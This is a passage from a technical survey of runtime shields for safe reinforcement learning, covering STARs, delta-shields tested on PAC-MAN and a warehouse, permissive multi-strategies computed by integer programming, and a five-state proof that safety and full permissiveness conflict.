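| Counter limit 20 | 9.86 | 275.9 s |

No strategy can earn more than 10. Even the counter with the lowest limit earned more than the memoryless strategy, with about the same learning time. Raising the limit from 10 to 20 added only 0.4 to the reward and made learning take more than six times as long. Since discounting makes distant rewards nearly worthless, a long deadline reduces the agent's total reward only slightly. If a designer can name an acceptable deadline, replacing "eventually" with "within 20 moves" is often the simplest solution.

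### Steering a trained policy with STARs

*Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) uses templates to shield a policy that is already trained. STARs are Strategy-Template-based Adaptive Runtime Shields. The shield requires knowledge of which transitions are possible, but not of their probabilities or the rewards. The policy should give every action a positive probability, and a designer can add a little randomness to one that doesn't.

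At each step, the shield takes the policy's probability for each action and changes it as follows:

1. Set the probability of an unsafe action to 0.
2. For a co-live action, subtract γ times the number of times the agent has taken it so far.
3. For an action in a live group, add γ times the number of visits to the group's starting states since the agent last took an action from the group.
4. Replace negative numbers with 0 and rescale so that the total is 1.
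5. Set every probability that is at most a small threshold θ to 0, and rescale again.

The number γ is the enforcement parameter, which controls how quickly the pressure builds. Take the robot that must keep delivering, and suppose its trained policy waits with probability 0.9 at each step. "Go" forms a live group by itself. After c waits in a row, the shield lowers the probability of another wait to 0.9 / (1 + γc). With θ = 0.05, this gives:

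| Enforcement parameter γ | Chance of ten waits in a row | Most waits possible |
|---|---|---|
| no shield | 35% | no limit |
| 0.01 | 23% | 1,700 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 170 |
| 1 | about 1 in 10 million | 17 |

The template allows waits of any finite length, but the shield must limit them at runtime. A smaller γ allows longer waits, so no γ is the most permissive, consistent with the impossibility proof.

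Anand and colleagues prove that the shielded policy follows the template and therefore meets the goal. If the designer computes the template as if an opponent controlled all chance events, the goal holds on every run. Otherwise it holds with probability 1. They also prove that small enough values of γ and θ keep the expected discounted reward as close as desired to the original policy's, provided the goal is achievable from every state. For average reward, the proof covers goals of the form "visit these states again and again" and also requires that every state be reachable from every other. Suitable values of γ and θ depend on the policy and the rewards, which are not available to the shield, so a designer has to find them by trial and error.

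Under those conditions for average reward, a policy that gives every action a positive probability meets such a goal with probability 1, even without a shield. Anand and colleagues acknowledge this and note that the visits may be extremely rare, so their main experiment measures how often the robot visits its target.

The experiment used 383 generated grid worlds with sides of 5 to 13 cells, random walls, a rewarding region and a target region. The two regions were far apart in 189 grids and close together in 194. A policy was trained for average reward alone, the shield was added, and target visits and reward were counted over 100,000 steps. The baseline made the policy's choices more random without steering it towards the target.

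At a similar average reward, the shielded robot visited the target much more often than the baseline, whose visits stayed rare at every setting. Raising γ increased the visits and lowered the reward, and both effects were stronger when the regions were far apart, since each trip took the robot away from its reward for longer. Steering therefore worked better than added randomness. The experiment does not show that STARs outperform other shields, because Anand and colleagues could not obtain the tools for the two closest methods. They also tested whether the shield could make a simulated lunar lander, trained to touch down safely anywhere, land on the pad, but they published only recordings.

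An operator can change γ while the robot is running. A delivery robot could use a low γ while its battery is full, so that it mostly follows its trained policy, and a high γ when the battery runs low, so that it heads for the charger.

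## Shields for PAC-MAN and a warehouse that limit added risk

A fixed limit on the risk of each action works badly when every action is dangerous. In the arcade game PAC-MAN, the player collects dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. Suppose the ghosts are close and the player has two possible moves, one that leads to capture with probability 0.2 and one that does so with probability 0.9. A limit of 0.05 rules out both, even though the first is much safer.

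In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018), Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues compared each action with the safest one available in the same state. They called their design a delta-shield, after the number δ that sets how much extra risk an action may carry. The paper was published in 2020 as *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields*.

### Two versions of the rule

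The designer picks a δ between 0 and 1. In state s, the shield allows action a if

δ · Q_min(s,a) ≤ V_min(s).

An allowed action can therefore be at most 1/δ times as risky as the safest one, which means twice as risky for δ = 0.5 and ten times as risky for δ = 0.1. A larger δ makes the shield stricter. With δ = 1 it allows only the safest actions, and with δ = 0 it allows everything. The shield lets the drone in front of the gap fly through it only if δ is at most 0.02/0.11, or about 0.18.

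The safest action always passes this test, so the agent always has at least one allowed action. Jansen and colleagues prove that the shield leaves V_min unchanged in every state, because it never removes the safest action. If the agent chooses a blocked action, the shield can replace it with the safest one. For agents that choose at random, Heck and colleagues apply the test to the average risk over the agent's distribution of actions.

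An additive version of the rule limits the difference in risk instead of the ratio:

Q_min(s,a) ≤ V_min(s) + δ.

Under the additive rule used here, a larger δ makes the shield more permissive. This rule is easy to confuse with the multiplicative one, under which a larger δ makes the shield stricter. Jansen and colleagues describe the additive rule in their introduction but formally define the multiplicative one.

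The next table shows the highest risk Q_min(s,a) that each version allows, next to the simple rule that compares Q_min(s,a) with p.

| Risk of the safest action | Multiplicative, δ = 0.5 | Additive, δ = 0.05 | Simple rule, p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.25 | no action allowed |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.55 | no action allowed |

In the last row, the multiplicative shield blocks nothing, not even an action that is certain to fail. This happens in every state where V_min(s) is at least δ, since no risk can exceed 1. The shield therefore has no effect in the states where the agent is in most danger. Jansen and colleagues let δ vary from state to state, so a designer can set δ to 1 wherever even the safest action is dangerous.

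### Keeping the safety model small

To compute Q_min for PAC-MAN, the designer needs a model of how the ghosts move. Jansen and colleagues built one by observing each ghost in small mazes. They divided the maze into zones relative to the ghost, such as "near" and "north", and counted which way the ghost turned when the player was in each zone. If a ghost turned north in 80 of 100 cases with the player in a given zone, the model gives that turn a probability of 0.8. Because the zones are relative, the same estimates work in any maze. The estimates rest on the assumption that a ghost behaves the same way wherever in a zone the player is.

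The full game has about 10⁵⁰ states, mostly because every combination of eaten and uneaten dots is a separate state. Since the dots affect the score but not the danger, they can be left out. This reduces the model for the classic maze to about 10¹² states, which record only the positions of PAC-MAN and the ghosts and whose turn it is. That is still far too many to analyse at once, so Jansen and colleagues simplified the computation further.

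The shields calculate risk over only the next ten steps, because over unlimited time the ghosts often catch the player whatever it does, so its possible moves would not differ in risk. A short look-ahead also limits the effect of errors in the ghost model, which build up over time. However, it leaves out any risk beyond those ten steps, and a game may last for hundreds.

They also computed the shield for each state separately, using only the states within reach in ten steps. They could ignore any ghost too far away to catch the player in that time. They computed the risk from each remaining ghost separately and then combined the results. For example, if two ghosts pose independent risks of 0.1 and 0.2, the combined risk is 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.1 · 0.2 = 0.28.

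Each computation then involved about a million states, which is manageable for a model checker, a program that calculates the probabilities of events in a model. The computations can also run in parallel.

However, treating the ghosts separately can underestimate the risk. Suppose the player is in a corridor with a ghost at each end. It could escape the left ghost by running right and the right ghost by running left, so the risk from each ghost alone may be 0. The combined figure is then also 0, but the true risk is higher because no single plan escapes both ghosts.

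### The PAC-MAN experiment

The player earned 10 points for each dot and lost 1 point for each step. Clearing the maze earned 500 points, being caught cost 500, and either one ended the game. The agent used approximate Q-learning, estimating the value of a move from only three features: the distance to the nearest dot, whether a collision was imminent and whether a ghost was one step away. Jansen and colleagues trained it for 300 games per maze, with and without a shield. The scores and wins below are from these training games, and the times are for a single processor core.

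| Maze | Ghosts | Score without shield | Score with shield | Games won without shield | Games won with shield | Time to compute shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 by 7 | 1 | −360 | 535 | 4% | 84% | 10 minutes |
| 17 by 6 | 2 | −196 | 254 | 4% | 40% | 18 minutes |
| 17 by 10 | 3 | −221 | −41 | 1% | 7% | 1 hour |
| 27 by 25 | 4 | −129 | 340 | 0% | 0% | 5.5 hours |

The shield raised the score in every maze, but it stopped most captures only in the smallest one. When there were three or four ghosts, they usually surrounded the player before it could finish. Jansen and colleagues attribute this to the ten-step look-ahead, which is too short to steer the player away from a trap that closes slowly. Treating the ghosts separately may also have contributed.

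In the largest maze, the shield delayed capture but did not prevent it. Because each dot takes at least one step, a score of 340 with no wins means the player collected more than 90 dots on average before a ghost caught it.

### The warehouse experiment

In the second experiment, the agent drove a forklift that collected packages from shelves and took them to an exit. Other forklifts were doing the same, and some corridors were too narrow for two to pass. The agent earned 20 points for loading a package and another 20 for delivering it, and lost 1 point for each step. It earned a bonus of 500 points for delivering all packages and lost 500 points for a collision, and either event ended the run.

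Most of the danger was near the exit, where all the forklifts had to go. Jansen and colleagues therefore shielded only the crossings closest to the exit, and varied how many.

| Crossings shielded | Average score | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −186 | 16% |
| 2 | −28 | 31% |
| 4 | 303 | 59% |
| 8 | 420 | 71% |

Shielding more than eight crossings made little further difference, which suggests that a designer who knows where the danger is can get most of the benefit by computing a small part of the shield. Still, 29% of the runs with eight shielded crossings ended in a collision.

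These experiments show that a delta-shield can help a simple agent during training. They provide less evidence about permissiveness, because Jansen and colleagues compare the shielded agents only with unshielded ones, not with agents under a zero-risk shield. Jansen and colleagues also don't report the value of δ or the share of actions blocked. They state in their abstract that shielded learning needs orders of magnitude fewer episodes, but the reported runs stop at 300 games, before the unshielded agents reach a similar score.

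The experiments ran on an ordinary desktop computer with a very simple learner, and are now mainly of historical interest. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests a shield that formally limits total risk to 0.01, using a neural-network learner on a PAC-MAN game with about 100,000 states.

### Two allowed risks that together break the limit

A delta-shield does not guarantee any limit p, and its rule does not include p. Like the simple rule, it uses Q_min, so it assumes the agent will act cautiously after the current action. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a series of bad choices can lead to failure with high probability.

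Heck and colleagues show the problem in a model with two choices. Applied to the drone, the model has two crossings followed by a landing. At each crossing, the drone can take a shortcut, where it crashes with probability 0.1, or a detour with no risk. At the landing, it crashes with probability 0.1 whatever it does. The limit is p = 0.2.

The safest plan is to take both detours, so V_min is 0.1 at both crossings. At either crossing, a shortcut followed by caution has a risk of

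Q_min(s, shortcut) = 0.1 + 0.9 · 0.1 = 0.19.

With δ = 0.5, the multiplicative rule compares 0.5 · 0.19 = 0.095 with 0.1 and allows the shortcut. It makes the same comparison at the second crossing and allows the shortcut there too. A drone that takes both has a total risk of

0.1 + 0.9 · 0.19 = 0.271.

| Shortcuts taken | Total risk | Within p = 0.2 | Allowed with δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.1 | yes | yes |
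| one | 0.19 | yes | yes |
| both | 0.271 | no | yes |

(Heck and colleagues give the limit as 0.1 in their introduction, but this must be a slip. At 0.1 even one shortcut would be unsafe, and their later calculation for the same model uses 0.2.)

Changing δ does not solve the problem. Any δ above 0.1/0.19, or about 0.53, blocks both shortcuts, and any smaller δ allows both. A designer could use a different δ at each crossing to allow only the first shortcut, but this would stop a drone from taking the first detour and then the second shortcut, even though that route's total risk is only 0.19.

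This happens because the shield tests each action separately and keeps no record of the risk already taken. Each shortcut adds 0.09 to the smallest achievable risk. The drone reaches the second crossing with probability 0.9, so the total risk is 0.1 + 0.09 + 0.9 · 0.09 = 0.271. A drone that takes ten such shortcuts before landing crashes with probability 1 − 0.9¹¹, or about 0.69, even though the shield allows every one of them.

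The same calculation shows how to make the additive version safe. If the agent makes at most h choices and each adds at most δ, the total risk is at most V_min at the start plus h · δ. A designer can therefore guarantee p by setting

δ = (p − V_min(start)) / h.

For the two crossings, this gives δ = (0.2 − 0.1)/2 = 0.05. Each shortcut adds 0.09 to the risk, so the shield now blocks both, even though the drone could safely take one. The guarantee makes the shield less permissive, and increasingly so as the number of choices grows.

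A delta-shield can even allow an action that exceeds the limit by itself. If the limit is p = 0.1, the safest action has a risk of exactly 0.1 and another has a risk of 0.14, the multiplicative rule with δ = 0.5 allows both. Heck and colleagues use a similar example to prove that, for any δ and p strictly between 0 and 1, the shield fails at the first step in some model.

### When the safest action has no risk

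The multiplicative rule can also be far too strict. If V_min(s) = 0, it becomes

δ · Q_min(s,a) ≤ 0,

and for any δ above 0, only an action with Q_min(s,a) = 0 satisfies it. Such an action keeps the agent in states where V_min is 0, at least when the shield counts risk over unlimited time. A run that starts in such a state therefore stays under the same restrictions as with a zero-risk shield, however small δ is. This was the case in all the models on which Heck and colleagues later tested the rule.

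As a result, giving the agent a safer option can make the shield block actions it previously allowed. With δ = 0.15, the drone in front of the gap may take either route. If it can also land without risk, V_min falls from 0.02 to 0 and the shield allows only landing, although neither route has become more dangerous.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a model in which both versions of the rule fail. The agent chooses four times between action A, which has no risk, and action B, which leads to a bad state with probability 0.1. The limit on the total risk over all four steps is 0.1, so the agent may take B once, at any step.

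Since the agent can always avoid risk by taking A, the multiplicative rule blocks B at every step. The additive rule with δ = 0.1 allows B at every step, and taking it four times gives a total risk of 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 0.34. With any smaller δ, the additive rule never allows B. Neither rule can allow B exactly once, because that requires tracking whether the agent has already taken it.

### The case for delta-shields

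Despite these problems, delta-shields take little computation to build and run. Once the designer has computed the risks, the shield only looks them up and makes one comparison. Multi-strategies that limit total risk, such as those of Dräger and colleagues, take more. Jansen and colleagues note that computing these strategies requires more computation than computing the probabilities, which was already the bottleneck in their experiments.

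They also considered a shield that would calculate the risk of each action as if the agent then did everything it could to fail, and block the action if that risk exceeded a limit. This would guarantee safety for any agent, but the shield might block every action in some states and too many in others. In the two-crossing example with p = 0.2, the worst-case risk at the first crossing is 0.19 for the detour and 0.271 for the shortcut. The shield would allow only the detour there, but either route at the second crossing.

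A delta-shield is also easy to adjust while the agent runs, because changing δ requires no new computation. In experiments by Jansen and colleagues, the shield lowers δ slightly to allow more actions when the agent stops making progress, and restores the old value once the agent moves forward again. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* similarly suggests tightening the limit when an agent approaches dangerous areas and relaxing it as the agent becomes more skilled.

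But in a state where the safest action has no risk, lowering δ in the multiplicative rule changes nothing until δ reaches 0, when the shield allows every action. Heck and colleagues call δ hard to tune, and in their later tests even the additive version often behaved like either a zero-risk shield or no shield at all.

The strongest argument for these shields is that they reduced failures in the experiments, even without a guaranteed limit on risk. The share of games ending in capture fell from 96% to 16% in the PAC-MAN maze with one ghost, and the share of runs ending in a collision fell from 84% to 29% in the warehouse. A proven limit would in any case have covered only the estimated behaviour of the ghosts and forklifts.

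A delta-shield is therefore a reasonable choice for training in a simulator, where a failure wastes some time and the designer mainly wants fewer failures. It is unsuitable when the total risk over a whole run must stay within a set limit. After choosing δ, the designer can compute the shield's worst total risk by finding the riskiest behaviour it allows, but must choose another δ if that risk is too high.

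### Probabilistic logic shields

The term "probabilistic shield" also refers to a method that changes how often an agent takes each action instead of blocking some actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (Yang, Marra and colleagues, 2023) describes a shield that multiplies the agent's probability of taking each action by the probability that the action is safe, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The safety probabilities come from a short program of logical rules combined with uncertain sensor readings. For example, if a car's sensors indicate an obstacle ahead with probability 0.8, and accelerating into an obstacle causes a crash with probability 0.9, then accelerating is safe with probability 1 − 0.8 · 0.9 = 0.28. Suppose the car would accelerate or brake with equal probability, and braking is always safe. The shield lowers the probability of accelerating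 from 0.5 to 0.5 · 0.28 / 0.64, or about 0.22, where 0.64 is the average safety of the original choice. The average safety rises to about 0.84. Yang and colleagues prove that this reweighting never makes the choice in a state less safe by the program's own estimate. The method needs only a model of what makes actions safe, not a full MDP, and a neural network can learn through the shield because small changes in the network produce small changes in the shielded probabilities. However, the shield never fully blocks an action that has any chance of being safe, and it sets no limit on the total risk of a run.

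## Allowing sets of actions under one limit on total risk

A delta-shield tests each action separately, so it let the drone take two shortcuts that together broke the limit. The alternative is to choose the allowed actions for all states at once and check their combined risk. Dräger and colleagues do this with multi-strategies, rules that give each state a fixed set of one or more allowed actions. A multi-strategy is sound if every policy that follows it meets the requirement from the starting state. For a risk limit, this means that even the riskiest choices among the allowed actions lead to a bad state with probability at most p.

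This guarantee also covers agents that choose actions at random or remember the past, because in an MDP no such policy is riskier than the worst memoryless one. A learning agent can therefore change its policy any number of times and still stay within the limit.

The worst-case shield that Jansen and colleagues considered also protects against reckless agents, but it is designed for an agent that may later take any action. A multi-strategy only has to protect against the actions it still allows. Blocking an action in one state can therefore make it possible to allow more actions in another, and the designer has to decide where blocking does the least harm.

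### Choosing what to block

Blocking action a in state s carries a penalty ψ(s,a). The static penalty is the sum of these penalties over all states, and the dynamic penalty is their highest expected sum along a run.

Dräger and colleagues find the sound multi-strategy with the lowest penalty by solving a mixed-integer linear program, a list of linear constraints in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. Standard software solves such programs. The version below is for static penalties and an upper limit on risk. It follows *Optimization-Based Robust Permissive Synthesis for Interval MDPs* (Huynh, Parker and Feng, 2025), but uses exact transition probabilities instead of intervals.

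The unknown y(s,a) is 1 if the multi-strategy allows action a in state s and 0 if it blocks it. The unknown x(s) is a number from 0 to 1 that is at least as high as the worst risk from s. The program minimises

Σ ψ(s,a) · (1 − y(s,a)), summing over all states and actions,

under four constraints:

1. x(start) ≤ p. The worst risk from the starting state is within the limit.
2. Σ y(s,a) ≥ 1 in every state s, summing over its actions. The agent always has something to do.
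3. x(s) = 1 in every bad state s.
4. x(s) ≥ Σ P(s,a,s′) · x(s′) − (1 − y(s,a)) for every other state s and every action a. The worst risk from s is at least the risk of each allowed action. If the action is blocked, the right-hand side is at most 0 and the constraint has no effect.

For dynamic penalties, the program has another unknown z(s) for each state s, which is the expected penalty from that state. It adds constraints of the same kind on z and minimises z(start). The expected penalty can be infinite, for instance if the agent can keep returning forever to a state with a blocked action.

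When the agent must reach a goal with at least a given probability, a loop can make the estimated probability too high. For example, if the robot may wait at the dock, the constraint for waiting is x(dock) ≤ x(dock). Any number satisfies this, so a solver could treat delivery as certain even though the robot may wait forever. Dräger and colleagues add variables that rule out such circular reasoning. A risk limit doesn't need them because its inequalities are reversed, so a loop can only make the estimated risk too high.

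If every penalty is positive, no action can be added to the best solution without exceeding the risk limit, since adding one within the limit would lower the total penalty. *Non-Deterministic Policies in Markovian Decision Processes* (2014) calls such a solution "non-augmentable". The paper uses a similar program for reward, which allows as many actions as possible while the worst allowed policy still earns nearly the highest achievable return.

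### The two shortcuts again

We can apply the program to the drone with two crossings. Each shortcut has a crash probability of 0.1, as does the final landing, and the limit is p = 0.2. Blocking either shortcut has a penalty of 1.

Constraint 4 for the shortcut at the first crossing is

x(first) ≥ 0.1 + 0.9 · x(second) − (1 − y(first, shortcut)).

If the multi-strategy allows both shortcuts, the same constraint at the second crossing gives x(second) ≥ 0.19, so x(first) must be at least 0.271, the risk of taking both, which contradicts constraint 1. The next table shows the lowest values that the constraints permit for each choice of blocked shortcuts. Blocking a detour does not help, because the detour is always the safer route.

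| Blocked shortcuts | x(second) | x(first) | Sound for p = 0.2 | Static penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.19 | 0.271 | no | 0 |
| first | 0.19 | 0.19 | yes | 1 |
| second | 0.1 | 0.19 | yes | 1 |
| both | 0.1 | 0.1 | yes | 2 |

Each shortcut is acceptable alone, and blocking the first is as good a solution as blocking the second. The dynamic penalty is also the same for both, since a drone that takes the first detour always arrives at the second crossing. The designer can break the tie by changing the penalties. If the second shortcut saves more time, the designer could set a penalty of 3 for blocking it, and the program would then block the first.

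### Hard in theory, uneven in practice

With more shortcuts, the choice becomes the knapsack problem, a well-known hard problem of packing the most valuable items into a bag of limited capacity. Suppose the drone serves n customers, each equally likely to place the next order, and each route has a risk-free detour and a shortcut with its own crash probability. The total risk is the sum of the crash probabilities of the open shortcuts, divided by n. The program must keep that sum within n · p and leave open the shortcuts with the largest total penalty. Each shortcut is an item whose weight is its crash probability and whose value is its penalty.

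Dräger and colleagues use the knapsack problem to prove that finding a sound multi-strategy within a given penalty is NP-hard, for both static and dynamic penalties. No known algorithm solves every large instance of an NP-hard problem in reasonable time. Computing V_min or a single safest policy in an MDP takes only polynomial time.

Run times in the case studies were longer than for computing a single policy, but most were manageable on a desktop computer with the Gurobi solver.

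| Case study | States | Time for one policy | Time for the best multi-strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing services on cloud servers | 34,953 | 0.1 s | 4.7 s |
| Choosing data sources for a phone app | 23,137 | 0.9 s | 48 s |
| Managing household energy use | 62,245 | 5.6 s | 19 s |
| Investing in a futures market | 21,593 | 2.2 s | 209 s |
| Forming teams of agents | 96,666 | 0.8 s | 3.8 s |

Another solver, CPLEX, needed about three minutes for the team-forming model and did not finish the investment model within five minutes. Solvers improve their answer step by step, so a designer can stop early and still have a sound multi-strategy, though perhaps not the most permissive one.

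Some of these multi-strategies blocked very little. For example, the investor had to buy shares immediately but could then act freely and still expect at least 90% of the highest achievable profit. In the energy model, the limit applied to the probability that a household ignores a rule for spreading demand. Lowering the limit from 0.1 to 0.01 raised the penalty from 52 to 186.

The number of states is a poor predictor of solving time. Huynh and colleagues solved a model with 113,036 states in about 3 seconds on a laptop, while one with 567 states took 43 minutes. The large model had only 88 more state-action pairs than states, so nearly every state offered only one action. The small one had nearly three actions per state. In states with more than one action, the multi-strategies kept 74% of the actions in the large model and 97% in the small one, compared with 24% and 33% for a single policy.

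### Blocking an action some of the time

So far, each state has had one fixed set of allowed actions. A randomised multi-strategy instead draws the set at random on each visit. Suppose it closes the first shortcut on 88% of flights and otherwise leaves both open. The worst total risk is then

0.88 · 0.19 + 0.12 · 0.271 ≈ 0.1997,

just within the limit, and the static penalty is 0.88 instead of 1. Dräger and colleagues prove that randomised multi-strategies can achieve penalties that deterministic ones, those with fixed sets, cannot. The guarantee is weaker in one respect, however. It holds before the draw, and a drone that finds both shortcuts open and takes them still has a risk of 0.271.

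There is always a best deterministic multi-strategy, because there are only finitely many, but with static penalties there may be no best randomised one. In the dock example, a robot that must eventually deliver will do so with probability 1 if the multi-strategy forbids waiting with probability ε at each step, for any ε above 0. The penalty is ε, which can be arbitrarily small but cannot be 0.

Randomised multi-strategies are also harder to compute, because the constraints would multiply unknown probabilities by unknown risks and would no longer be linear. Dräger and colleagues therefore allow only probabilities that are multiples of 1/M, such as 1/100, and add states to the model to represent the random draw. They also prove that a multi-strategy never needs more than two different sets in any state, which reduces the computation. With M = 100, the smaller cloud model still grew from 8,841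 states to 29,447.

The gains varied widely. With a five-minute time limit, the best penalty found fell from 2 to 0.38 for a sensor network but only from 264 to 263.95 for team forming, and it did not fall for the investor. A finer grid of probabilities sometimes gave a worse result because the solver ran out of time on the larger program.

### Merging safe policies can be unsafe

Dräger and colleagues wanted controllers that could adapt when an action became unavailable. In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for MDPs* (2015), Junges, Jansen and colleagues used multi-strategies, which they call permissive schedulers, to let an agent learn safely. In one test, a robot crosses a grid while avoiding a janitor who wanders at random. The robot has a model of how the janitor moves but not of how much fuel it will use on each kind of floor, so it has to find the safe route that uses the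 least fuel by trial and error.

Ideally the robot would explore inside a multi-strategy that contains every safe policy and no others. Junges and colleagues give a small example where no such multi-strategy exists. An agent chooses between a and b in one state and between c and d in another, with a limit of 0.3 on the probability of reaching a bad state. Choosing a and c leads to the bad state with probability 0.36, and the other three combinations are safe. Those three combinations together use all four actions, so a multi-strategy that includes them all must also allow a with c.

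Merging worked for the water tank because none of its safe policies took any risk. With a positive limit, a policy that takes a risk in one state may be safe only because it takes less risk in others, and a set of allowed actions does not record which policy each action came from.

One could instead list the combinations of actions that must not occur together, but the list can be very long. Junges and colleagues describe a chain of n doors leading to a bad state. At each door, a careless action always lets the agent through, and a careful one does so with probability 1/2. If the limit on the probability of reaching the bad state is 0.5^(n/2+1), any n/2 careless actions exceed the limit and any smaller number does not. With 20 doors, the list would contain 184,756 sets of ten careless actions.

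### Learning in rounds

Junges and colleagues therefore explore one multi-strategy at a time. Each round has four steps:

1. Compute a safe multi-strategy that leaves out the policies already considered.
2. Let the agent learn the cheapest policy inside it with Q-learning, recording the true cost of every action it tries.
3. Compute the lowest cost that any policy could have, safe or not, using the recorded costs and an optimistic guess for untried actions.
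4. Stop if the cheapest policy found so far is cheap enough for the designer, or if its cost equals the lower bound from step 3. Otherwise start another round.

The program excludes a policy by adding one constraint, that the new multi-strategy must block at least one of that policy's actions. Junges and colleagues use a solver that accepts new constraints without restarting. The solver does not minimise a penalty, so their program keeps adding actions until it can add no more.

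If the learned policy's cost equals the lower bound, the agent has found the best safe policy, because no policy has a lower cost. Otherwise, the rounds continue until no safe multi-strategy is left. By then the agent has considered every safe policy, so Junges and colleagues can prove that the method eventually finds the best one. The proof assumes that learning succeeds in each round. Their implementation covers only deterministic policies, although a randomized policy can sometimes have a lower cost at the same risk.

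In the drone example, suppose the first shortcut saves five minutes and the second saves three. If the first multi-strategy blocks the first shortcut, the drone learns to take the second. The next round can open the first shortcut and block the second, and the drone then finds the better plan. But the lower bound comes from a drone that takes both shortcuts and saves eight minutes. No safe plan saves that much, so the method has to go through all the remaining safe policies to confirm that this plan is the best.

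The experiments show the same weakness. Besides the janitor grid, they include a machine that must follow a line and an explorer that must report over unreliable radio channels before it moves too far. The times below are the times taken to compute the multi-strategies.

| Model | States | p | Rounds | Time | Cost of best policy found | Lower bound | True lowest safe cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
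| Janitor | 625 | 0.1 | 1 | 813 s | 88.6 | 84 | 88.6 |
| Line following | 455 | 0.01 | 13 | 306 s | 716.5 | 715.9 | 716.0 |
| Explorer, small grid | 823 | 0.08 | 3 | 105 s | 57.3 | 0.3 | 54.5 |
| Explorer, large grid | 1,495 | 0.12 | 7 | 1,319 s | 78.2 | 0.42 | 72.9 |

In the janitor grid, the robot found the best safe policy in the first round but could not confirm that it was the best, and a second round did not raise the lower bound. The explorer's lower bound was nearly useless because an explorer that never reports uses very little energy. A single multi-strategy can also exclude much better policies. In the explorer's first round on the small grid, the best policy within the multi-strategy had a cost of 113.3, more than twice the true minimum, even though no more actions could be added without exceeding the risk limit.

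Junges and colleagues also found a flaw in counting allowed actions. By blocking the one action that leads into a large part of the model, a solver can allow every action in that part without adding risk, since the agent never gets there. The multi-strategy then looks permissive but confines the agent to a small area. Dynamic penalties don't solve this, because the blocked action still counts as only one, however many states it leads to. Requiring the solver to keep certain states reachable made it drastically slower.

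### Starting from full freedom

The method in *Permissive Supervisor Synthesis for Markov Decision Processes through Learning* (Wu, Zhang and Lin, 2017) works in the opposite direction, first allowing everything and then looking for a policy that breaks the limit. If it finds one, it considers only the paths that the safest policy would never take, and forbids the one by which the unsafe policy is most likely to reach a bad state. An algorithm called L\* then builds a small automaton that blocks the forbidden paths, and the search starts again. L\* can generalise too far, so the method also looks for paths that the automaton blocks unnecessarily and restores them.

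The automaton has memory, so it can allow an action after one history and block it after another. In a small grid world where the limit applied to the next five steps, building the automaton took 4 rounds and gave 5 states with a limit of 0.6. With a limit of 0.5, it took 14 rounds and gave 18 states. The final worst risks were 0.573 and 0.498, close to their limits. In the worst case, the work grows exponentially with the number of steps, and Wu and colleagues do not prove that their automaton blocks as little as possible.

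### The price of ignoring the past

A fixed set of allowed actions cannot depend on what the agent has already done. The drone can safely take no shortcut, only the first, or only the second. The multi-strategy has to block one of the shortcuts, which rules out one of these safe plans. A rule that blocked the second shortcut only after the drone had taken the first would allow all three.

A designer can get this rule by splitting the second crossing into two states, one for each route the drone may have taken there. The multi-strategy then blocks the second shortcut in only one of them, and the dynamic penalty falls from 1 to 0.9, the probability that the drone survives the first shortcut. But each split adds states and yes-or-no unknowns to a program already hard to solve.

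Heck and colleagues measured the effect of memory on safe shields that they built from an agent's recorded choices. In a simulated drone delivery with p = 0.2, a shield with memory allowed 66% of a greedy agent's choices and a memoryless one allowed only 24%. But in a power-management task with p = 0.05, the memoryless shield allowed more of a random agent's choices (99%, against 84% with memory), because a memoryless shield can apply what has been recorded about a state to every visit. Neither shield minimised a penalty, so the figures are only a rough guide to what the best multi-strategy would lose.

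## A five-state proof that safety and full permissiveness conflict

Memory solves the problem of the two shortcuts because the drone reaches the crossings one after the other, but it doesn't help when the risky choices lie on different branches and a single run passes through only one of them. Heck and colleagues use this to prove that, for every risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is an MDP in which no shield is both safe and maximally permissive.

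The example has five states: a start, a left state, a right state and two final states, one good and one bad. From the start, the agent moves at random to the left or right state, with probability 0.5 each. In both of these states, it has a safe action, which always leads to the good state, and a risky action, which always leads to the bad one. The limit on the probability of reaching the bad state is p = 0.5.

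| Action on the left | Action on the right | Total risk | Within p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| safe | safe | 0 | yes |
| risky | safe | 0.5 | yes |
| safe | risky | 0.5 | yes |
| risky | risky | 1 | no |

A maximally permissive shield has to leave the first three policies alone, and a safe one has to change the last.

### The proof

Suppose that some shield does both and supervises the reckless agent in the last row. The shield must change what this agent does on at least one side.

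- If it changes the risky action on the left, it also changes it for the agent that is risky only on the left. That agent was safe, so the shield is not maximally permissive.
- If it changes the risky action on the right, it does the same to the agent that is risky only on the right, which was also safe.

Either way, the shield violates either safety or full permissiveness. Once the run has gone left, the reckless agent and the agent that is risky only on the left have behaved identically, and both propose the risky action. They differ only in what they would have done on the right, which this run will never reach. The shield has the same information in both cases, so it must respond the same way.

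The proof covers a very broad class of shields. Heck and colleagues let a shield use the full history of the run, including the probabilities with which the agent chose its actions, and replace a choice with any other. More memory or computing power therefore would not remove the conflict. Partial correction would not remove it either. A shield that swapped half of all risky actions for safe ones would lower the reckless agent's risk to 0.5, but it would also change the two agents that are risky on only one side.

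A program that could inspect the agent's whole policy in advance, and not just the run so far, could compute the total risk and interfere only if that risk exceeded p. But a shield is supposed to work with any agent, including one whose policy is a large neural network that nobody can analyse. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gets around the theorem by having the agent instead declare in advance how much risk it will take in each possible next state.

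Heck and colleagues extend the example to limits other than 0.5 by letting some runs fail or succeed before the agent has a choice. With p = 0.1, for example, the start could lead to the left and right states with probability 0.05 each, straight to the bad state with probability 0.05, and otherwise to the good state. An agent that is risky on one side then has a total risk of exactly 0.1, and one that is risky on both sides has 0.15. The conflict disappears at p = 0, because a risky action on one side already exceeds the limit, whatever the agent does on the other.

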